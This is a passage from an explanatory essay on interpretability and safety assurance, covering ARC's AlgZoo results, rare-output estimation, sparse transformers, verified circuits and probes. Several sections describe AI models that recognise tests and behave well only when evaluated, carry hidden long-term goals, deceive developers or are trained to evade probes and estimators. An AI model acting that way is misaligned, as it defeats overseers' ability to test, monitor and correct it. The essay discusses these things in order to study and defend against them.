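Four of these bits may be counted twice, because in each of the four outer wedges the ratio of a₀ to a₁ equals the size of one of the weights in W. Without them the total would be 36. More than half of the total comes from the near-equality in the last two wedges. In the hand-built version, this equality holds because every weight is 1 or −1. In the trained network, no simple rule produces the near-equality, so it has to count as a coincidence that training selected for.

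ARC considers this network fully understood and finds it plausible that training supplied about 40 bits of selection. Nobody has measured that number separately, so calling the network fully understood is partly a judgement. The ten weights take up 160 bits at 16 bits each, so even for a network this simple, the explanation is only about four times shorter than the network. It also explains the network's accuracy rather than the exact value of every output.

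### From 32 parameters to 432

The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the input, so checking every region quickly becomes impractical. The weights of the 432-parameter network take up about 6,900 bits at 16 bits each. An explanation that used 11 bits per region would be longer than the weights after about 630 regions.

The 32-parameter network has four hidden neurons, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC found approximate symmetries in it, so one check could replace several. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand this network, although they are less sure than with the smaller one. They also used their analysis to build a network by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

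The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons and reads ten numbers. ARC decoded five of these neurons. Neuron 2 approximately holds the largest number so far, leaving out the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that record. Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls short of the record. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the latest. The table shows what they would hold if these descriptions were exact and the network read 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 1.2:

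| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the last row, neuron 7 shows that 1.2 is not the largest number so far, and neuron 6 shows that it would be the largest without 1.5, so 1.2 must be the second-largest. Neuron 1 continues the series by leaving out the number two places before the latest.

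The other 11 neurons are mostly harder to decode because they connect strongly to many others. ARC's descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and the errors grow as the neurons get more complex. Above all, ARC couldn't turn these observations into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. By the standards of most interpretability research, decoding five neurons that clearly contribute to the task would be a success, but ARC considers the explanation incomplete because it doesn't establish why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than, say, 80%.

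### Attempts since January 2026

ARC challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies.

One reader, Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons". Removing almost any neuron lowered the accuracy sharply. But when Keane set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, the network was always right, so its mistakes seem to come from interference by the other numbers. Keane then examined which neurons are active at each step. Once this pattern is fixed, every step is linear, so the steps combine into a single matrix, and the logits vary mainly along one to three directions. However, each of the 90 possible placements of the two largest numbers needs its own matrix. Keane found the activity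 patterns by running the network, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to derive them from the weights.

Another reader went further in a comment on *Returning to ARC*, an August 2026 post in which Paul Christiano explains why he came back to lead the organisation. The reader reports calculating the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights, and used Anthropic's Claude Fable to help summarise the work. According to the summary, the network makes mistakes when two numbers of neighbouring rank are too close together, and adding up these cases gives an accuracy of 0.953019, exactly the figure from sampling. The exact match is a reason for doubt, because sampling would need tens of billions of runs to be reliable to six decimal places, so a separate calculation should differ slightly from any ordinary sample. If the method instead sorts the errors in one sample by cause, the total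 will match that sample even if nobody understands the network. ARC's test with noisy copies would distinguish this kind of sorting from a calculation based on the weights.

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights. The method describes the inputs as a normal distribution and calculates how this distribution changes from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matches the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method tracks only the simplest departures from a normal distribution. Training can make much more complicated departures important, so the estimator would need advice about which of them to track.

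ARC then opened the problem to outsiders with a contest. It encourages entrants to use AI models because it expects the models to become much better at such research. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced more than $150,000 in prizes and networks with 32 layers instead of 8. These networks are also random. One entry, described in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. It runs every network on the same set of well-spread inputs, which improves the estimate without explaining anything about the network, so a good score is evidence of understanding only if the estimate is also mechanistic.

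Explaining trained networks was still an unsolved problem in late August. In a talk on 31 August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) presented matching sampling as a practical intermediate target and described it as surprisingly difficult even for models with dozens to hundreds of parameters. Replying to comments on Christiano's post, ARC called explaining the AlgZoo models a "huge milestone" that it had not yet reached.

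### A short solution that the network doesn't use

Finding the second-largest number takes one line of code in a language with a sorting function. ARC also built a network by hand that does it with a clear method and 99% accuracy. The network has 22 hidden neurons and extends the series that neurons 7, 6 and 1 begin. For each of the ten positions, it calculates the largest number in the list with that position left out. The result is the second-largest number when the largest is left out, and the largest number otherwise.

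A task can therefore have a short solution that a trained network doesn't use. The hand-built network is easy to explain because its neurons follow one recipe, but ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to that recipe. Explaining the hand-built network's 99% accuracy doesn't explain how the trained network reaches 95.3%.

The comparison is limited because the trained network didn't have room for the hand-built solution, which uses 22 hidden neurons and 726 parameters. It may have had to compress ten regular features into 16 neurons, which would make each neuron harder to read. Training networks with 22 or more hidden neurons, some of them starting close to the hand-built solution, would show whether training still avoids the clear method when the network has room for it.

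*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) rules out this difference by comparing networks of the same size that produce the same output. Each network draws one picture by calculating a colour for every point. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. In the bred network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, similar changes mostly distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts.

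Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' representations fractured and entangled. "Fractured" means that a network computes one thing in several unconnected pieces, for example by drawing the left and right halves of a symmetrical skull separately. "Entangled" means that parts which should be independent affect each other. A fractured network resembles a bag of heuristics, in which several neurons cover cases that one rule could handle. A fractured mechanism usually takes longer to describe than a unified one, but its description may still be much shorter than the network. If the two halves of the skull use similar computations, one can describe the first half and then list how the second differs.

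Each of Kumar and colleagues' networks only had to memorise one picture. A language model must handle inputs it has never seen, which may favour more unified solutions. Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis. Their evidence still supports the point about AlgZoo, because it shows that networks can behave identically but use different mechanisms.

### How to interpret a failed search

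When researchers fail to find a short explanation, they may have divided the network into the wrong units. The weights of small modular addition networks looked like noise until researchers found the Fourier features. The 432-parameter network may also need different units. ARC examined mostly single neurons, while Keane found that the logits vary along a few directions for a given set of active neurons. If wrong units are the problem, changing them should sharply reduce the total surprise without a much longer search. The new description should also work for other networks trained on the task. ARC provides five more with the same architecture and different random seeds for such checks.

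The search may also have been too short. AlgZoo has been public for less than a year, and few people have worked on it. If so, the best explanation should keep improving as researchers and AI agents put in more work. A plateau would be harder to interpret, because a long search can still miss an explanation that exists. ARC cites indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe it can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A scrambled program may have a very short explanation that nobody could find by examining it. This is one reason ARC wants to observe networks during training, while the structure is forming, and not just examine the finished weights.

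Even for a small network, an explanation may be hard to find. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (October 2026) studies ReLU networks that are three neurons wide but can have many layers. It proves that counting the inputs on which such a network outputs zero is as hard as counting the solutions of a general logic puzzle, which nobody knows how to do quickly. The proof uses networks built to encode such puzzles, so it doesn't show that trained networks are this hard. But it does rule out a fast general method for calculating the exact accuracy of every narrow network, unless the puzzles' solutions can also be counted quickly. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder to explain than ordinary MLPs, because they use the same weights at every step and interesting structure can build up. The AlgZoo results may therefore make trained networks in general look harder to explain than they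 are.

An explanation can cover a network's main mechanism and still leave a remainder that has no structure. This was a problem for the proofs about Max-of-K models, where small, unexplained errors added up. A mechanistic estimate can work better than a proof here, because it allows the errors to be treated as random until someone finds a pattern in them. Researchers could test whether the remainder has structure by replacing the unexplained part of the weights with random numbers of the same size and spread. If the accuracy stays the same on average, the original values contained nothing that needed explaining. The unexplained part of the 432-parameter network probably does have structure, since removing almost any neuron does serious damage.

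The last possibility is that the network is explanatorily irreducible. The evidence for this could become strong even without a proof, and the most useful addition would be a control experiment. Researchers could take networks with a known short explanation, such as ARC's 22-neuron network, and disguise them by reordering and rescaling the neurons and adding a little noise. They could then ask people or AI agents who don't know where the networks came from to explain them. If these searchers miss the known explanation, their failure to explain the trained network is only weak evidence that it is irreducible. If they reliably find it, but their best explanations of the trained network are all about as long as the network itself, whatever units they use, irreducibility becomes the most likely interpretation.

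Researchers could also estimate how many bits the network needs by rounding its weights more and more coarsely until the accuracy changes. If 2 bits per parameter were enough, describing the network would take fewer than 900 bits, plus the rounding scheme, and any claim that it needs several thousand would be wrong. But the rounded weights wouldn't explain why the network works, so this test can refute irreducibility in the sense of description length without providing a mechanistic estimate.

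The results on the 432-parameter network so far slightly favour the view that attempts to explain it failed because they used the wrong units or too little effort, rather than because the network is irreducible. Five neurons follow a regular series, and Keane's analysis found simple behaviour in the rest under certain conditions. Neither finding would be expected if the network had no structure at all. However, nobody has run a control of this kind, so it is unclear how good the searches are.

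### Bets on whether explanations exist

Christiano describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. For example, simulated billiard balls might gather on one side of the table, or a search method that should work 1% of the time might work 99% of the time. He argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the cause well enough to predict the result approximately. He expects neural networks to differ from these systems only in being more complicated, and thinks this bet is very likely to succeed. The second bet, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding an explanation of a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network.

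The successes of mathematics and physics may be a biased sample of problems, because scientists tend to choose problems they expect to explain and drop those that lead nowhere. Christiano's bet also allows an explanation to treat anything without a visible pattern as random, which makes the bet easier to win. This rule is sensible for estimating averages, but it means a good explanation in his sense need not account for each individual answer.

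ARC has tried to state the first bet precisely enough to test. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were threes instead of 10%, there would have to be an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from February 2025, applies this to reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

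For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a circuit that behaves randomly, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about 1,024 such cases. The probability that there are none is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have none for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns ten final zeros into ten ones. The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is always a reason when a circuit has no such cases. More precisely, it states that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice and meets two conditions. For every circuit with no such cases, some advice of moderate length makes the program accept, and for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

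If the 99% were 100%, the advice would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. The weaker version allows the program to make occasional mistakes, as we would expect if the advice is a convincing argument but not a proof. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with an additional assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself.

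A trained network is also a kind of coincidence, because it performs far better than a network with random weights. ARC writes that if the conjecture turned out to be false, it might lose faith that networks are explainable and change its research direction. But the step from circuits to networks is informal, and being right 95.3% of the time is a much milder coincidence than the one in the conjecture. Even if the conjecture is true, the advice may be longer than the circuit, and there may be no feasible way to find it. The conjecture therefore supports Christiano's first bet but not the second, and it gives no reason to expect explanations much shorter than the network.

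Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a related view from philosophy, that networks which generalise contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. On this view, a network that works on new inputs must have picked up some of the structure of its task, and interpretability means making that structure explicit. The five decoded neurons fit this view well. It is less useful for predicting how long an explanation will be, because a bag of heuristics can also generalise, and extracting every rule might not produce a short explanation.

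Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are much more pessimistic in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They doubt that anyone can compress a model with terabytes of weights into an explanation a person could grasp. They compare AI models to other complex systems, which scientists usually study through overall patterns rather than part by part, and they point to years of interpretability methods that looked promising but achieved little. They recommend working with high-level representations instead.

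ARC can accept much of this objection because it doesn't expect people to read its explanations. ARC says an explanation of a chess network should let a computer predict how often the network wins, with less computation than playing the games, though it wouldn't teach anyone chess. The objection is stronger against researchers who want explanations that people can read. However, an argument about the size of whole models doesn't rule out short explanations of narrow behaviours, and past failures may be due to poor methods.

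AlgZoo is a problem for both sides. The 432-parameter network is not a complex system on the scale that Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind, so its size can't be why nobody has explained it. Either something else makes trained networks difficult to explain, or the methods are still immature. ARC's plan, meanwhile, requires explanations of networks billions of times larger. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already identified finding explanations as the likely main technical risk. ARC now hopes to describe a network's structure through compression, possibly with a series of programs that reproduce the network. The first would be as short as a training recipe but very slow, and each of the others would be longer and faster.

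An ARC researcher conceded in 2026 that ARC didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems can do the work themselves. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

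## Checking safety when no short explanation is available

If ARC's search fails, or if large networks turn out to be explanatorily irreducible, people will still have to decide whether to use them. Irreducibility would mean they couldn't use a short account of a network to work out what it will do in every situation, including ones nobody thought to ask about. They could still try to prove a single property of the network, measure how often it fails, or train a different network for the same job.

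### Proving one property

Suppose a network with billions of parameters recommends insulin doses, and a line of ordinary code then lowers any dose above 10 units to 10. As long as nothing bypasses that line, the pump never delivers more than 10 units at once, just as the earlier lookup machine could never give an answer above 198. The proof of this limit doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it still holds if the developers retrain the network or someone tampers with it.

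The guarantee is narrow because a dose within the limit can still be wrong. Ten units may be far too much for a particular patient, and a network that always recommends zero also stays within the limit. Proving that the dose is right would require a definition of the right dose and some knowledge of how the network calculates it. The compact proofs for Max-of-K models used both, but those models were very small.

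Developers can limit a language model's output in a similar way. If they set the logit of one token to minus infinity, the model never writes that token. It may still express the same idea by spelling the word with other tokens or using a synonym.

"Does not deceive" is much harder to state. Whether "the tests passed" is deceptive depends on whether they did pass, what information the model had about them, and what the reader will conclude. No list of forbidden outputs captures the property, because the same words can be honest in one conversation and deceptive in another. The proof about doses can ignore the rest of the network because every dose goes through the same line of code. There is no single place to check for deception, because it may depend on how the model interpreted the question, what it recalled and which facts it left out.

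Developers could create a bottleneck by training a second network to score answers for deception and blocking every answer that scores above 0.5. The proof is then easy again, but it shows only that no answer with a high score gets through, and a deceptive answer with a low score still can. ARC's long-term plan also depends on a scoring function, which must define mathematically how good an output or its consequences are, even if it is too slow to use. Without such a definition, nobody can calculate how often a model will cause a catastrophe.

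### What testing alone establishes

Testing requires no explanation of the network at all. Suppose a network passes a million independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1,000,000p)

If the failure rate were 3 in a million, the chance of seeing no failures in a million tests would be about e⁻³, or 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3 in a million. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 3,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses would take 3 billion tests without a failure. A single failure among the million tests would raise the bound to 4.7 in a million.

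The calculation assumes that the tests are independent samples of the inputs the network will receive in use, and that the testers recognise every failure. A million small variations on 100 prompts may provide little more evidence than 100 tests.

The test result no longer limits the failure rate if the inputs change in an unknown way. For example, a network might fail only on dates after 2030, and no test with an earlier date would reveal it. If the testers know how large the change is, they can still set a looser bound. If no input becomes more than 100 times as common as it was in testing, the failure rate can rise at most 100-fold, so a bound of 3 in a million becomes 300 in a million. There is no such limit for inputs that never occurred in testing.

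A capable model could make this problem much worse by recognising tests. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that an AI system with the goal of being deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation, and that current systems already recognise when they are being evaluated. If a system behaves badly only when it detects no sign of a test, more tests of the same kind provide no further evidence about how it behaves in use.

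### Estimating rare outputs from the inside

Some change in the inputs would be tolerable if failures were rare enough. A failure rate of 1 in a trillion stays below 1 in a billion even if every failing input becomes 500 times as common. Random testing can't realistically establish a rate that low. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) therefore studies methods that use more than random samples of a network's behaviour.

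Wu and Hilton worked with language models of one, two and four layers and eight precisely defined distributions of input text. The task was to estimate how often a given token is the model's top prediction on a random input. The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. The single token stands in for a dangerous output, which makes the property easy to state. To find the true probabilities, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. This is barely enough, because a token with a probability of 1 in a billion would be the top prediction only about four times.

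They compared two kinds of method. One, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects for how much more common the search makes them. Suppose 1 input in 100 million produces the token. If the search makes such inputs 10 million times as common, 1 sample in 10 does. Each of these counts as one ten-millionth of a hit, so the estimate is again 1 in 100 million.

The other kind of method extrapolates from activations. It runs the model on, say, 10,000 random inputs and splits each final vector into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. Pairing each of these parts with every remainder gives 100 million artificial vectors, and the share that produce the token is the estimate of its probability. In Wu and Hilton's comparison, importance sampling was more accurate than this method, and both were more accurate than ordinary sampling.

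*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found serious weaknesses in both methods. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no input that produces the token and estimates a probability of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because it treats the two parts of each vector as independent when they may not be.

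Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Start with many typical activation vectors.
2. Keep those in which the target token comes closest to having the highest logit.
3. Copy and slightly vary these vectors, and reject any copy that falls below the current threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token has the highest logit.

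If a tenth of the vectors pass each of nine thresholds, the estimated probability is 1 in a billion. On average, the new method's estimates were closer to the truth than the recombination method's, although they varied more from token to token. But when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the recombination method performed better.

An auditor would probably prefer that heavier penalty, because an overestimate wastes effort but an estimate of zero can easily be mistaken for a guarantee. None of these methods provides an upper bound, so any of them may underestimate a danger. The new method draws its vectors from a distribution fitted to real activations, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to extreme activations to which that distribution assigned too little probability.

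These experiments concern one token at a time. Parulekar and Liu also describe work on complete answers by Angell and colleagues, who steer a copy of a model towards harmful answers, sample from the copy, and calculate how often the original would give such answers. Their method is closer to what a safety audit needs, but it covers only the prompts that someone has chosen.

ARC has since turned to random networks to develop a general theory of estimation without sampling, as Hilton explains in his talk *Low probability estimation*. In one experiment, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* estimates how often an output exceeds a threshold. With roughly the computation needed for 5,695 samples, its method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of about 2 in a million. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually find no outputs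 above the threshold.

Researchers could also train a network to reduce such an estimate. A rare but disastrous event may never occur during ordinary training, in which case the network doesn't learn to avoid it. An estimate calculated from the weights could account for the event even if no one has observed it. ARC believes good estimates for frontier models would make it possible to catch a model that is only pretending to be aligned, even if it behaves well on every training input. So far, the researchers have used this approach to train a small network to imitate a random one, and the approach was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They still need a way to handle trained networks, as well as inputs that no formula describes, such as real text. Training against an estimate could also produce a network that exploits the estimator's errors, so ARC wants an estimator that resists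 this.

The lack of a short description of a network would not rule out any of these methods. They produce a number, and the information they use about the network can be as long as the network itself.

### Training networks that are simpler inside

ARC's hand-built network for finding the second-largest number suggests that a network may be hard to explain because of how developers trained it, not because of its task. Developers could therefore try to train networks that are easier to explain.

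In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few connections. The team then looked for the smallest circuits that could handle 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

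One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that second signal determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a high average indicates a list within a list. Gao and colleagues realised that this should fail on long lists, because the average for two open brackets falls from 0.2 over 10 tokens to 0.02 over 100. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

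Explaining the bracket circuit added to testing by allowing the researchers to predict a failure on a new kind of input. But a short explanation doesn't make a network safe, since this circuit's mechanism is easy to describe and still gives wrong answers for long lists.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose the circuits they studied in detail for their apparent simplicity, spent about a day on each, and acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". To apply the method to an existing model, they trained a sparse model alongside it, with connections that translate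 between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed the ordinary model's answer too, but they consider this result preliminary.

Understanding a few circuits is also different from understanding a whole model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked a language model to write a rule for when each weight matters. They then switched the weight off except where the rule applied, and checked on new text whether this preserved most of the weight's effect. The rules worked reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% of those from another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

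Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still lack a reliable rule. Even a complete list of rules would be long. A 40-character line of code takes 320 bits at 8 bits per character, while a weight and its position in a sparse matrix take about 25 bits. Each rule would be readable, but the list would be more than ten times as long as the weights it describes, unless many weights shared a rule.

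Limiting the number of active neurons may hurt a model's performance less than removing weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) gave each layer of a small model that writes children's stories 8,192 neurons but let only eight activate at a time. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could predict when it would activate with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an equally good ordinary model and 50% for guessing. A circuit with a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction. But each circuit explains only one prompt, and the model has more than 40,000 neurons to combine. When the researchers trained an ordinary layer to imitate a sparse one, each neuron in the ordinary layer mixed the functions of about 150 sparse neurons. Counts of heuristics based on single neurons in ordinary models may therefore miss many heuristics.

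Researchers are also trying larger models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to suggest steps in formal proofs, and set up to 90% of the weights to zero. At 90%, about 42 million nonzero weights remain, which is around the size at which Gao and colleagues ran into difficulties.

### Building in verified parts

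Developers might instead verify one component and reuse it in a larger network. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) tried this with addition in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*. They call a model "known-good" if researchers understand its algorithm and circuits, have identified and tested all the unusual cases, and find that it makes at most one mistake in a million.

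An earlier model with one layer was about 99% accurate but failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222, in which a carry passes through several columns. Someone who knows how addition works can write such sums as test cases, but random tests can easily miss them. Quirke and colleagues report that a carry passes through every column in only 0.002% of five-digit sums, so 1,000 random tests have a 98% chance of including none of these.

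The new model has two layers and sorts each pair of digits into one of three classes. A pair that sums to 10 or more always produces a carry, a pair that sums to 9 produces one only if it receives one, and a pair that sums to 8 or less never does. By combining these classes across the columns, the model can work out the carries before it writes the first digit. Quirke and colleagues confirmed the role of each component by ablation, and found the same algorithm in seven models that differed in size and training.

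They then copied the weights of an addition model into a larger network and trained it on both subtraction and addition. In one such network, addition used 42 of the 48 inserted components, and subtraction with a positive answer used 40. The reuse made the larger network easier to analyse. But most of the inserted components now had several functions, so the original verification no longer covered everything they did. When the researchers tried to preserve the verified part by restoring its weights every 100 training steps, accuracy fell.

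"Verified" here means that experiments support the account of the circuit, not that anyone has proved it correct. The accuracy standard is also hard to confirm with random tests, because one mistake in a million is compatible with a true rate of 4.7 in a million. Much of the assurance therefore comes from knowing the unusual cases. Those are known for addition because it has a complete mathematical description, but nobody has a comparable list for honesty.

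A verified part is easier to preserve outside the network, for example as an ordinary calculator program that the network can call. The program's correctness then doesn't depend on training. The network still controls when the calculator runs, which numbers it receives and how its result is used, so a proof about the calculator covers only the calculation.

### Probes, and how much understanding to aim for

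A probe can be useful even if nobody understands how the network computes the information the probe detects. For example, linear probes could read the board state from Othello-GPT's activations, even though the network computed it with many local rules. To monitor a language model for dishonesty, researchers could collect honest and dishonest answers from the model, train a probe to distinguish the activations that produced them, and run the probe whenever the model is in use.

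*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to this kind of work. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on concrete tasks with today's models. Nanda also recommends that researchers start with simple methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when these fail. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises evaluations, in which adding a vector to the activations worked better than more complex methods. He had already told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he was "a big convert to probes", as one of several tools that each add some confidence. The interview's host, Wiblin, summarised the hope as detecting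 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques.

Gao and colleagues' sparse models are an example of the ambitious approach, which aims to explain a mechanism completely. ARC shares this aim. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defended such long-term research by arguing that it is almost impossible to foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned the effects of their theories before developing them. This is a reason to fund some research without an immediate use, but it doesn't help to choose which, since people could have made the same argument for programmes that failed.

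If large networks are irreducible, the ambitious approach may never produce an explanation that people can use, while probes could still work. But researchers measure a probe's accuracy on examples, so probes share the limits of testing. A probe may have learned to recognise the style or topic of the dishonest examples, and it may miss a kind of dishonesty that the examples didn't include. A complete explanation could reveal such a gap, as the explanation of the bracket circuit did for long lists.

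When failures are rare, a probe can also raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose it catches 99% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. In a billion uses with 3,000 failures, it catches 2,970 and misses 30, but it also flags about 10 million harmless answers. The probe is still useful if a second check can sort the alarms with little compute, but a person could not read them all. The 30 misses are an average, and a model trained to avoid the probe could cause many more.

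Barez and colleagues warn that interpretability risks creating false confidence from partial understanding and diverting effort from other safety research. Current evidence favours the pragmatic approach for models already in use, because no one can explain them completely and simple tools sometimes work. The evidence is a weaker guide to which approach will work for much more capable systems. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's work as a backup for that case.

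### Whether a bag of heuristics is more or less dangerous

If a model's behaviour comes from a bag of heuristics, there may be no single goal that researchers can find, inspect and correct. Its failures may also be local, so someone who corrects the A4 rule in OthelloGPT, for example, learns little about the next faulty rule. Rules that agreed on almost all the training data may also conflict on new inputs, and 1,000 rules form about 500,000 pairs that could conflict.

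On the other hand, to deceive its developers over a long period, a model would have to recognise many different opportunities, pursue the same aim in each and avoid giving itself away. Unconnected rules that respond to local patterns would be very unlikely to do this. So if researchers could show that all of a model's behaviour comes from such rules, they would have less reason to expect a hidden plan.

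No one has established this for any language model. The evidence comes from narrow tasks and mostly from single passes through a network, but a model can use heuristics in every pass while following a plan across thousands of passes. A bag of heuristics could also carry out a compact plan, just as the late neurons in arithmetic may read from a compact representation of the sum. Dangerous behaviour doesn't always require a plan, either. A single rule that makes a model more careful when the input looks like a test would make its test results misleading.

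Christiano warns that if a model drifted towards long-term goals and behaved well in evaluations because of them, training would reinforce the change. Such reinforcement can make rules that began separately work together, so their coordination would no longer be a remarkable coincidence.

The two dangers require different checks. Random testing is best at measuring scattered local failures, provided the kinds of input stay the same, and fixed limits on outputs can contain some of the damage. A second network can help by checking the first if the two rarely fail on the same inputs. Two networks that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent, but networks trained on similar data may share heuristics, as the bracket mistake suggests. A coordinated plan is harder to detect by testing, because the model may behave well whenever it recognises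 a test. However, such a plan is more likely to leave a common trace in the activations, which a probe or a partial explanation could reveal.

### Rules for systems with incomplete explanations

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* relates a model's accuracy to the length of a faithful explanation. It concludes that governments and companies should design AI governance assuming that explanations are always incomplete, and that researchers should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

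The premise is sensible, since researchers can't yet fully explain a network with 432 parameters. That is stronger support than the paper's theorem, which sets a minimum explanation length that can be very low. The word "always" goes too far, because some small networks have nearly complete explanations, and a regulator could reasonably require such a network where it is good enough.

Explaining only the important parts is good advice when someone can identify them in advance, as with the maximum insulin dose. It is less helpful for failures nobody has anticipated. An important part may also be complex, and the theorem does not guarantee that it has a short explanation.

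*The Limits of AI Explainability* makes the stronger claim that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. It calls this a regulatory impossibility theorem and suggests that some current proposals implicitly demand the impossible. The claim is convincing when applied to a rule that requires a short and perfectly accurate explanation of every possible system, because some systems are more complex than any explanation of a given length.

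A rule that allows a small error may still be possible to satisfy for the systems people build. The Complexity Gap Theorem guarantees only that a much simpler explanation is wrong on at least one input, and one mistake in a billion may well be negligible. The same paper proves that an explanation of a model's behaviour in a limited region can be much simpler than one of the whole model. A bank might be unable to explain its entire lending model but still be able to explain accurately why it refused one applicant and what would have changed the decision.

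Regulators can avoid the impossible demand by specifying the property, the range of inputs, the tolerated failure rate and the kind of evidence they will accept. For the insulin pump, they could require a proof that no dose exceeds the maximum and test results showing how accurate ordinary doses are. No existing method can give a failure rate for deception by a frontier model that remains reliable when the inputs change, so a rule requiring one would in effect prohibit the model. Regulators might have good reasons for such a rule, but those would be the present lack of evidence and the possible harm, not a theorem about the length of explanations.
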